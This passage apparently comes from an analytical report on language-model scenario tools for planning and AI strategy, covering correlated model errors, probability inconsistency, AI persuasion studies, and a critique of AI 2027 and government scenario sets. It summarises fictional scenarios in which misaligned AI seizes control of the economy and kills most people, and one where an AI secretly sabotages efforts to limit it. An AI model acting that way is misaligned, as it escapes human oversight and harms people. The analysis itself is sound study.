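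Planners can also generate far more text than they need and keep only the pieces that differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a text only if it is far enough from all the others. This left about 300,000 texts, which shows that selection can recover a lot of variety. These "scenarios" were questions for testing AI models, not descriptions of the future. The paper also gives examples of pairs that count as different at various distances. In one, a manager and the head of a start-up both ask how to tell their staff about bad financial news, which a planner might well consider the same scenario.

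### What a thousand similar scenarios are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information similar estimates carry. Suppose the planner uses each scenario to estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a disruption at the port, and then averages the estimates. There are n of them, each with variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. The two are equal when

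m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 scenarios have a correlation of 0.3, m is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, so they carry about as much information as 3.3 independent scenarios.

| Scenarios written | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The effective number of independent scenarios can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scenarios, however many the model writes. At a correlation of 0.3, ten scenarios are enough to reach most of that limit.

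*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copies of one model share errors in a related setting. Copies of a small 2024 model bet against one another on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

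Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, and giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The researchers tested only fairly small models on questions with two possible answers, so today's leading models could behave differently.

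Nobody has measured ρ for a set of scenarios, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration. The similarity scores in the earlier studies can't substitute for a measurement of ρ, because two texts can use similar words and lead to different estimates.

The analogy also holds only if the planner wants an average, but people mostly use scenarios to find possibilities they had missed. If 999 scenarios describe coups and one describes a drought that lowers the water in a canal, the drought scenario may be more useful than all the others. Writing scenarios in bulk can therefore be a reasonable way to search, if someone notices the unusual one. The formula applies when a manager treats agreement among a thousand scenarios as a thousand pieces of evidence.

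### When a count looks like a probability

Suppose the port closes in 400 of the thousand scenarios. A manager could easily mistake this for a 40% chance of closure, since the figure looks like a survey result. She would be less likely to do this with four scenarios, because few people expect four stories to be a representative sample.

As with simulated crises, the share of scenarios with a given outcome depends on how the scenarios were made. When Abdelwahed and colleagues ran their simplified oil crisis through Polyscene, one of the two scenarios ended in an embargo. Allowing four events per scenario instead of three would add a scenario without an embargo, lowering the share from a half to a third.

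A language model's counts are no easier to interpret. Asking for "contrasting" scenarios will produce more upheaval than asking for likely ones. Even if the request is neutral, the count measures how often the model writes about closed ports, which may partly reflect how often journalists and novelists do.

This risk is inferred, since none of the scenario experiments described so far asked readers how they interpreted such counts. It is plausible mainly because a set of scenarios without probabilities gives readers no other number to use.

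Counting simulated outcomes can be a sound way to estimate probabilities when the estimates can be checked against what happens. Weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs with rain to estimate the chance of rain. They can compare these estimates with the actual weather every day and correct them, but a planner looking twenty years ahead has no similar record to check against.

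### Probabilities that can't all be right

Asking a model directly for the probability of each scenario avoids the problem with counts, but the answers may contradict one another. If a tool queries the model about each event in a separate conversation, nothing ensures that the answers are consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on the chance that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. In one especially bad case, the model gave 40.0% for a slightly negative return, 38.3% for a slightly positive one, and 81.7% for a return in either range. The first two add up to only 78.3%. An imaginary gambler who bet on the two separate ranges and against the combined one, at the model's own odds, would make money whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. (People usually make the opposite mistake, giving the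 parts more than the whole.)

The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent a model is. It ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the best model to 20 cents for the worst. Models answered less consistently when questions linked two stocks or several days. This matters for scenarios because every scenario links several events.

Irrelevant remarks, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this," also made the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely more inconsistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The inconsistency almost disappeared when they asked that model about all 14 events in a single request. They didn't try this with the other models.

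Newer models vary just as much in how consistent their probabilities are. Suppose a model puts the chance of a failed harvest at 20%, the chance of a port closure after a failed harvest at 50%, and the chance of a closure otherwise at 5%. Its overall probability of a closure should be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models' direct estimates matched the figures calculated from their other estimates in this way. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

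Some models did worst on the questions that most resemble scenarios, where several linked claims all had to be true and the evidence was in words instead of numbers. On these questions, the average gap was equivalent to about 15 points for Gemini and 19 for Haiku at a probability near 50%. Models that wrote out more reasoning were no more consistent. Potash compared the models on only 95 items, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. A planner can therefore use a contradiction as a warning sign years before anyone knows the outcome.

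Software can remove most of the contradictions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts together. This cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Just moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. Forecasts can be consistent and still wrong, for example when they treat a very unlikely outcome as certain.

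### Detailed text persuades, accurate or not

Researchers have measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale than they have measured any effect of scenarios. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. The most effective instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

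Most scenarios are documents, which persuade less than conversations. Talking to a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. But those figures imply that the short message still moved opinions by about 7 points.

Accuracy seems to matter little to the audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models competed with people, including four world debating champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experimental groups, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims. People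 whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

In an experiment with 304 people, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's view, while very definite language could put them off. Scenarios are similarly detailed and don't claim to be certain. They may persuade for the same reason, but that is a guess, because these experiments mostly measured opinions on policy or answers to questions, and nobody told the participants that they were reading one future among several.

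The best evidence against alarm is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small partly because the chatbot never mentioned the subject to 40% of the people in the stealth group.

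A manager reading scenarios, by contrast, is reading about the subject she has to decide on. In that respect she is closer to the people who had the open conversation, although a scenario doesn't usually argue for a conclusion. Persuasion also fades, and in the study with the debaters the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But a board may vote the same afternoon it reads the scenarios, before any effect has had time to fade.

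### Choosing the scenario that suits

Suppose the owner of the neighbouring port wants the shipping company to rent a berth there. The owner has a model write scenarios, looking for one that makes closure of the usual port seem frighteningly believable. If one scenario in a hundred does this well, a set of four has about a 4% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴), while a set of a thousand almost certainly contains several. The owner can then present the best one alongside three dull alternatives, and the company's managers will see what looks like an ordinary set of four.

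No study seems to have measured the effect of selective presentation with scenarios, but one of the political experiments tested something similar. Hackenburg and colleagues had models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, so there was less to choose from. If so, selective presentation has less effect when the options are similar, and prompts that make scenarios more varied would also help anyone looking for one that suits their argument.

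People could always slant a set of scenarios by hand, as Shell's planners did in 1972 with the scenarios they meant to discredit. But writing a thousand to find the right one took too much work, and a human author would have known she was slanting the set. Now that scenarios can be produced in bulk, a planner can mislead herself without meaning to, because if she skims a thousand and keeps the ones that seem plausible, she will probably keep those that match what she already believes.

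Because models can write scenarios quickly, a sceptical director could also have one produce a rival set before the meeting ends. This protects the company only if a sceptic is present, has time to do it, and knows that the first set was selected from a larger one.

### When everyone asks the same model

If twenty shipping companies ask the same model about the same port, they may all prepare for a coup and none for a dock strike. They may also all try to rent the same few berths at a nearby port. Each company would look well prepared on its own, and the weakness would show only when they all needed help at once.

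Models do tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three now-outdated models on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also tended to overestimate the chance of the event happening, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

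Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable. Some of the correlation also comes from the measure itself. If an event with a 10% chance happens, three excellent forecasters who all said 10% will each be off by 90 points in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of results, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. Companies that each buy the best model available may therefore get less variety than they expect.

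Models that make the same errors on quiz and forecasting questions may also leave the same gaps in scenarios. This is an inference, though the studies of similar answers support it. It is less certain that companies with similar scenarios would make similar preparations, because they give a model different information, disagree about what it writes, and have different assets to protect. People also thought alike without AI, as the studies of Russia's future showed, and companies that hire the same consultants may get similar advice. Whether models make this worse depends on what they replace. A company may lose nothing if it used to copy its industry's standard forecast, but it could lose a lot if it relied on its own eccentric specialists.

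### Scenarios that come back as training data

Organisations publish many of their scenarios, and developers train new models on text from the internet. Future models could therefore learn from scenarios that earlier models wrote, and become even more likely to describe the same futures. People who read those scenarios might come to expect those futures. This is still a hypothesis, since no study appears to have traced published scenarios into a later model's output or into a company's plans.

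*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained models on model-generated text. The models gradually lost the rarest material and produced increasingly uniform text. That would be especially harmful for scenarios, because surprising futures would come from the rare material. But a model also trained on plenty of new human writing may lose much less, and scenarios make up a tiny part of any model's training data.

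Machine-written text also turns up where researchers expect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource a small sample of human answers to compare with the models' answers. They suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

The evidence on people's expectations is weaker. Spiro checked whether human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions, all open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but the forecasts were also moving towards the correct answers, which explained the shift, and the models had no clear influence beyond that. People's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' before the launch (correlation 0.87). Models may therefore have picked up these biases from human writing, though five subject areas are too few to be sure.

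The test could easily have missed a real effect. If the models' influence was as large as Spiro's best estimate, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 500 such questions. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models at the time, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A manager with no forecasting record has more reason to follow a model's polished scenario about an unfamiliar country.

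## What have scenarios contributed to AI strategy so far?

AI strategy covers the large decisions that governments, AI companies and funders make about AI. A government decides how much computing capacity to build, which safety tests to require and what to seek in an international agreement. A company decides whether to release a new model and how much to spend on protecting it from theft. A charitable foundation decides which safety research to fund, often years before anyone can tell whether it chose well.

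Scenarios appeal to people working on AI strategy for much the same reason they appealed to Shell. A data centre or a treaty takes years to set up and is hard to undo, and whether it works depends on several uncertain things. But scenarios about AI are even harder to judge than scenarios about oil.

### Why scenarios about AI are hard to judge

Well-informed people disagree widely about when machines might overtake experts at nearly all intellectual work, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. By contrast, forecasters estimating the odds of a deadly clash in the South China Sea could start from how often such clashes had happened.

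Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced a set that British officials had built in 2023 and published only in April 2025. It cites tests by METR, which measures what AI models can do. In March 2024, the best models succeeded around half the time on software tasks that took a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they did so on 12-hour tasks, which means the task length had doubled roughly every three months.

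Scenarios can also affect the events they describe, because governments and companies read them and may act on them. A story about an arms race might persuade two governments to slow down, in which case it would look wrong because they heeded it. It could also help start the race by persuading each government that the other will race. Another problem is that the people who know most about AI have interests of their own. For example, the British officials took advice from people at Google DeepMind and IBM, and it would have been hard to do without such advice.

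### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), is a single story that describes step by step how AI might surpass people at every intellectual task within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record, wrote it with colleagues including Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advises politicians on AI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists a venture capitalist whose firm had made an early investment in Anthropic. The scenario gives readers reason both to expect rapid progress, which benefits investors, and to worry about it, which benefits campaigners.

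In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its models can do nearly all its coding, and China steals one of them. The models improve themselves so quickly that within a year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every intellectual task. They have also become misaligned, which means they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Someone leaks a memo about the warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

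The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to carry on, the AI systems gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and narrowly keeps control.

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained how the team chose these events. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but always choosing the most likely event would have made it too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks the team probably still included too few surprises.

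AI 2027 doesn't quite fit Spaniol and Rowland's definition of a scenario, because its story follows a single course until late 2027. It also includes forecasts of computing power, dates and AI capabilities, which planners in Shell's tradition would have left out. Readers can use those forecasts to check part of the story.

### How its predictions have held up

The team has graded its own work twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (mid-2026).

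| Prediction | The team's grading |
|---|---|
| AI agents appear in 2025 but few people use them for everyday tasks | Correct |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Wrong: the lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI takes over much of the work of coding in early 2026 | Correct |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly correct |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
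| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Not yet |
| The public comes to see AI as a much more important issue | The largest error, on the survey the team had chosen |

For predictions with numbers, the team estimated AI's pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the story. Their estimate was about 65% in the first grading and 70% to 90% in the second. In the story, coding is almost fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and happen at the end of 2027.

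This is a respectable record, and few people who write scenarios check them at all. But the team chose the measures and how to combine them, and in the first grading the result ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the averaging method. The second grading dropped some older predictions, so the rise in pace may partly reflect that change. Some predictions were also easy, and the team admits that one was already true at publication.

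A fairer test would compare the story with what other people expected at the time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* would be a good starting point, since it analyses a survey of forecasts for the same year. The story's successful predictions are also mostly about what AI can do. The parts that would matter most to a government, such as whether AI systems develop hidden goals and whether officials would vote to slow down, remain untested.

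The team has moved its dates in both directions. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at almost every intellectual task. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027 when he began writing the story and 2028 when it came out, and he later moved it to 2030. Lifland's was about 2035. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, then brought his date for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a podcast interview, Lifland gave roughly a 20% chance that this milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance that it takes until the late 2030s or beyond.

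### How much depends on a few numbers

The mid-2026 update includes a simple method for estimating when coding will be automated, which shows why such estimates are fragile. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

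But people disagree even about today's speed-up. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because the programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well be too optimistic, gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other numbers and changes only the starting point.

| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Time to full automation of coding | Date |
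|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | 13 months | Summer 2027 |

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that this method, two others and the grading of AI 2027 all gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for the other methods himself, so the results are less independent than they look. The team acknowledges in the update that it may have favoured numbers that confirmed its views, though it tried not to look at the results first.

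AI 2027's original model had a worse version of this problem. It extrapolated the length of the tasks AI could do, and allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings takes at most 6 ÷ 0.1, or 60 months. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks within five years, whether it starts at four minutes or four hours. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this takes ten years. Lifland agrees that changing this one assumption can change the results a lot.

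An earlier forecast of AI progress went wrong in a similar way. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's forecast was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year makes algorithms about 4 times better, while improving by 200% a year makes them 243 times better.

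### Does one vivid story inform or mislead?

Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with finding problems in the timelines model that led the team to change it. But he thinks titotal was wrong to dismiss the value of such exercises in general. A story can be useful even if the model behind its dates is poor.

The objection to the story itself is that readers remember it as expressing more certainty than the team had. The year in its title is earlier than Kokotajlo's median at publication. In its more likely ending almost everyone dies, though Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than half. The story's AI systems come to value things like power and resources for their own sake, an outcome Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

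The full story was unlikely even to the people who wrote it. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Multiplying that by 15% for the goals and 50% for the killing gives a rough probability of 1.5%, without counting the theft, the leak or the vote.

Lifland replies that any story this specific will be unlikely, since whatever happens will include many unlikely details. The team tried to get the main points right, such as the speed of progress, misalignment and the involvement of governments, and filled in the rest because vague claims are hard to dispute. This is a good answer for readers who keep the main points separate from the details, but the experiments on narrative bias suggest that many readers won't. Lifland says some people did fixate on 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median.

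The team wrote the second ending partly to prevent this, because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure. While working on it, they tried for some time to write a version in which the world slowed down long enough to be confident of controlling AI, but they couldn't find political assumptions they thought realistic. This resembles Wack's experience that the search was more useful than the finished scenarios. However, a team's failure to imagine a solution is weak evidence that there isn't one.

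AI 2027 has probably done more good as a set of claims to debate than it could as a basis for policy. Johnson and titotal could correct its model because the team had published enough detail for others to find errors. But a minister who read only AI 2027 would have prepared for one future, and her readiness would depend on a few numbers that nobody can measure well. Rival scenarios would have reduced this problem. Lifland hoped other people would publish some, but was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

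### Sets of futures for governments

The British government's 2026 set describes five futures and gives no probabilities. Officials had built the earlier version with more than 70 experts. They chose five drivers, which they call "critical uncertainties", and gave each two extreme values. This made 2⁵, or 32, combinations. They threw out combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The new version has six drivers:

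- how capable AI becomes
- who controls it and who can use it
- how secure it is
- how widely people adopt it
- how many jobs it replaces
- how far countries cooperate

AI progress slows in two of the scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI causes less disruption than people expected, while in "Open Frontier", freely available models spread both economic benefits and crime. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth", where people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms, and in "Transformation Economy", where AI pushes unemployment to recession levels. In "Take-Off", AI starts outperforming experts at nearly everything in 2029.

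The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy and ask how it would fare in each. Leaving it out also avoids the problem of readers reacting to the scenario. Kokotajlo's team made a similar choice in mid-2026, when it decided to set its dates as if AI developers would go as fast as they technically can. But if governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether those dates were right.

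The report treats probabilities as out of scope, but it still makes some judgments of likelihood. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated". In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete in that market. An official who reads the findings alongside the scenarios may conclude that Open Frontier is one of the less likely futures, without learning how much less likely or why.

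In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) concentrated on AI's abilities. They interviewed nine experts and described four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four, and they assigned no probabilities. The experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions.

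That conclusion is honest, but a government can't prepare equally for everything between a standstill and AI that surpasses people. The conclusion also dated quickly. The paper used information up to October 2025, and in its "Progress Stalls" scenario AI stays at roughly that level until 2030, but models were well past that level within a year. Progress could still stall at a higher level. The British officials had already dropped the possibility of a stall, since even their lowest capability score for 2030 means AI substantially better than in 2026.

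Other organisations have published similar sets of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* has three, which differ only in how fast AI improves. The institute looks only three years ahead because it thinks anything further off is too uncertain to be useful for decisions.

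All four sets therefore vary the speed of AI progress. That choice is obvious and probably right, but the sets could share the same gaps, much like the studies of Russia's future. They also have people and ideas in common. Hamish Hobbs, who led the OECD paper, was an outside adviser on the British report. Like AI 2027, Take-Off includes an arms race with China, an AI that secretly sabotages attempts to limit it, and a leaked memo. The officials may have borrowed from AI 2027, or both teams may have drawn on arguments already common among AI researchers. Either way, the events that appear in both shouldn't count as two independent warnings.

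### Playing the future instead of writing it

Some groups run war games about AI. Academic researchers developed Intelligence Rising, in which teams play rival governments and AI companies and decide over several rounds what to research and whether to cooperate. The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercise, in which someone also plays the AI systems.

A game can reveal conflicts that a writer would overlook. Someone writing a story can have two governments sign a treaty in a sentence, but players have to agree on its terms while each suspects the other of cheating. A player who has held back a dangerous model and watched a rival release one may understand the pressure to release better than someone who has read about it. Language models can play these roles much faster, but then officials miss the experience of playing them.

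Games are more useful for finding out where a plan might break down than for forecasting. As with simulations run by models, the share of games that end in an arms race isn't the probability of one. The rules may reward racing, or the players may all have read AI 2027. People also take risks in a game that they wouldn't take in office.

### Has any of this changed a decision?

The exercises have different purposes, which makes their influence hard to compare.

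| | AI 2027 | British and OECD sets | Strategy games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A small team writes one story with two endings | Officials and experts build contrasting futures | Players respond to each other's moves |
| Probabilities | Separate forecasts of dates and capabilities | None | Not part of the result |
| Intended user | The public and people who work on AI | Policymakers | The players |
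| Known effect | Wide attention, and new recruits to AI safety by Lifland's account | Officials use them to test policies | Unclear |

None of the published accounts discussed here identifies a decision by a government, company or funder that a scenario changed. The Government Office for Science reports that its scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them, which shows that officials find them worth using. In its one detailed example, the health department adapted three of the five scenarios and tested them in interviews with doctors, regulators and others. This work sharpened the scenarios, but the office doesn't mention any resulting change in policy.

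The health department also left out both scenarios in which AI progress slows. It treated highly capable AI as a given, reasoning that the real question was how Britain would use it. That may be a sensible way to save time, but it means the exercise couldn't show whether the department's plans would waste money if AI turned out to be less useful than expected.

The OECD paper's documented influence is its contribution to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of AI risks that many governments read. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions this contribution. It doesn't establish whether any government acted on that part of the report.

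AI 2027 reached far more people than the team expected. Lifland thinks that many people are now entering AI safety because of it, and that they understand the dangers more clearly than if they had come to the field another way. These career decisions could turn out to be its largest effect. But Lifland is judging his own work, and some of those people would probably have entered the field anyway.

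Published accounts could easily miss a scenario's effect on a decision. Governments seldom explain what persuaded them, and an AI company that delayed a model after reading a scenario would have little reason to announce it. As with Shell, it would also be hard to separate the scenario's influence from the influence of surrounding events. For example, an official who became more worried about AI in 2026 had seen a year of rapid progress as well as many stories about it.

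Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has since tried a more direct approach. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, which puts it closer to Berger's school in France than to Shell. Lifland told AXRP that writing a scenario forces the team to work out what rules an agreement would need and how each side would respond. Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development had already criticised the idea. They mainly reject the belief that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, and adding detail about the agreement will not answer that objection.

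## How should an AI scenario tool for AI strategy be designed?

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to build a national computing centre, a large building full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It can build now, lease computing power from commercial suppliers in stages, or wait two years. A centre takes years to build and its chips become outdated quickly, so a wrong choice would be expensive. The ministry wants to use a scenario tool, software that uses a language model, alone or with other methods, to produce or test scenarios for a decision.

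There seems to be no published trial of a complete tool on a decision like this. The evidence covers individual steps of such a tool, and most of it comes from other tasks. In the table, "trial" means a randomised experiment on the safeguard itself, "analogy" means evidence from a different kind of work, and "judgment" means there is no evidence of either kind.

| Step | Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
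| Define the decision | Fix the options before anyone writes a scenario | Judgment |
| List the drivers | People write their own before they see the model's | Trials on essays and lists of ideas |
| Write the scenarios | Give the model one combination of driver values at a time | Analogy with product ideas |
| Write the scenarios | Use models from several companies | Analogy with product ideas and news stories |
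| Check the scenarios | Test each one against written rules | Judgment |
| Check the scenarios | Attach a source to every claim about the present | Judgment, and the practice of two companies |
| Trim the set | Merge near-duplicates | Analogy with climate scenarios |
| Compare the options | Keep the stories apart from the probabilities | Analogy with experiments on stories |
| Keep the set current | Choose signs to watch and a date for revision | Judgment |

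### Fixing the options

The ministry first writes down its options and the date by which it must choose. If officials read the scenarios before doing this, someone who wanted the centre could keep adjusting the proposal until it did well in all of them. The ministry can still add options later, because a good scenario may suggest a new one, such as sharing a centre with a neighbouring country. Whoever adds an option should record when and why, and the ministry should then compare all the options again.

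Knowing the decision also helps officials choose useful questions. At Fazer, the Finnish food company, managers began by asking what would happen if sales or margins fell sharply. Ramirez and colleagues report that these questions were too focused on the company itself, so the team asked instead what might change in its markets and raw materials. For the ministry, a useful scenario question is "What if foreign suppliers stop selling us chips?", because losing that supply would affect the three options differently. The question of whether the centre will go over budget belongs in the cost estimate.

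### People's drivers before the model's

Next, officials and outside experts each write a list of drivers alone. The tool saves these lists before it shows anyone the model's list.

The best evidence for this order comes from an experiment on written arguments, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The researchers gave 393 people a set of documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision about a civic problem. They also randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all. An essay's score depended mainly on how many valid arguments it contained.

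| When people had the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People in a hurry did better with the chatbot from the start, while people with enough time (30 minutes) did better if they began alone. The reversal is too large to be luck, although none of the score differences within the 30-minute group is statistically significant by itself. In that group, people who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided and contained about as many arguments.

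The chatbot used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current one might supply better arguments. But people with 30 minutes who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it, and a newer model might not change that. An official who has to defend the decision in parliament needs to remember the evidence. The ministry has months, so its staff should start without the chatbot. If a supplier gave the ministry one hour to accept an offer, the same experiment would be a reason to use the chatbot immediately.

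*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment with GPT-4 in which 60 people thought of arguments supporting a health claim. Half could use the model from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first. Those who began alone produced more ideas, and their ideas were less like the model's. They also spent about 24% longer on the task, which may explain some of the extra ideas. The lower similarity is partly built into the design, since they wrote at least three of their ideas before seeing any of the model's. The ministry wants some drivers that didn't come from a model, which is a good enough reason for it to have people write their own ideas first.

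Having people start alone doesn't stop the model from influencing them later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI system's recommendation and then reassessed the case. On average they moved about halfway towards the recommendation, and they moved further under time pressure. An expert who began at 20 and saw the AI's 40 would typically end near 30. Moving halfway may be sensible if the AI is good, but nobody can tell from the final answer what the expert first thought. In the scenario tool, the saved lists keep a record of people's first thoughts.

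Order also matters when people only read. *First Impressions*, a 2026 experiment on product reviews, found that AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when shown before customer reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The ministry's staff should therefore read one another's lists before the model's.

The tool should label each driver with its origin. Suppose the officials listed demand for computing power and the supply of foreign chips, and the model added an international agreement to limit the largest AI systems. The officials may have overlooked something important, so someone should look into the model's addition. Staff should also take care to keep any driver that only one official listed, because it could easily get lost when they combine the lists.

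### Writing and checking the scenarios

The ministry chooses three drivers: whether demand for computing power keeps growing or disappoints, whether foreign suppliers sell freely or restrict sales, and whether governments limit the largest AI systems. The tool prompts the model to write scenarios for one of the eight combinations at a time. If the ministry asked only for eight contrasting futures, the model might write six about chip shortages.

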